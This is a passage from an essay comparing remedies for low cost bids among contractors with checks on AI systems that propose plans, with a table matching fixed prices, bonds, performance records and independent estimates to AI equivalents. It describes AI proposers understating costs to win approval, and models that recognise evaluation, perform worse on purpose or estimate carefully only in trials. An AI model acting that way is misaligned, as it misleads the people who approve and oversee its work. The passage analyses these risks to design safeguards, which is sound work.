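Someone has to apply each of these remedies, and that person may prefer the low estimate. The British defence ministry had independent cost estimates and sometimes left them out of its plans. A manager who wants an AI project approved would be tempted to do the same.

Suppose the converted accounts are worth as much to the company as 8 hours of computing. With corrected estimates of 9 or 10 hours, the company should reject all three plans. But the manager leaves out the corrections and submits Plan A at 4 hours. After those 4 hours, the system needs another 6 to finish. That is less than the 8 hours the accounts are worth, so the company continues and uses 10 hours in total. This can happen without the manager or the AI system lying, because the estimate in Plan A was 4 hours.

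If developers then train on choices like this one, the next system may give even lower estimates, though nobody has tested this.

An approver with nothing to gain may also stop paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start to accept them by habit, and may then take the blame for decisions they didn't really control. They suggest making approval quick for routine work and requiring a written reason when stakes or uncertainty are high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends explicit approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment.

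A company could go further and show the corrected figure by default, let someone outside the project set the ratios, and record who overrides them. Like the legal duty that Gray proposed for the defence ministry, these steps would give staff a rule to point to when they refuse a low figure. But senior managers who want the project could change the rule.

### Easier or harder to discipline than firms

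The table compares what each remedy needs with its nearest equivalent for AI proposers.

| Remedy | What makes it work among firms | Nearest equivalent | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | The bidder pays the overrun | A hard limit on time or computing | None on whether it deters low claims |
| Bond | The bidder or a surety loses money | A provider's deposit, or a penalty in training | Proposals only |
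| Performance record | The firm wants more work | Correcting claims with past results | Corrected confidence improved one auction |
| Milestone payments | The buyer can check progress and stop | Tests at each stage, with a backup system | Proposals only |
| Questioning low bids | An honest firm can prove its advantage | Testing the claimed saving | None on cost claims |
| Scoring rule | The firm pays for broken promises | Training on relative accuracy | Proofs and a toy experiment |
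| Independent estimate | The estimator gains nothing from approval | Another model, checked against known results | Tests found many shared errors |

The main argument that AI proposers are easier to discipline is that buyers can test them. A buyer can have an AI system estimate old programming jobs without showing it the outcomes, then use the same version for the new job. Buyers can't test a builder this way on 200 finished bridges. AI proposers that lose don't go bankrupt or leave the industry, so the buyer can keep competitors available. Developers can also retrain a system that underestimates, which is probably easier than changing a construction company's habits.

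However, an AI system could give careful estimates in a trial and low ones in a real competition. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which advanced models recognised that researchers were evaluating them, or deliberately performed worse. Three rival plans may also come from three copies of one model, leaving the buyer with much less competition than it thinks. The system itself has no savings, career or reputation to lose.

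Whether AI proposers are easier to discipline than firms probably depends on the job. Testing and correction should make them easier to discipline on small programming tasks that a company orders every day and can check automatically. But a company that builds one factory every ten years has few past results to use in correcting a proposer's claims, and the developer will probably have replaced the AI system that planned the factory before anyone knows what the factory cost.
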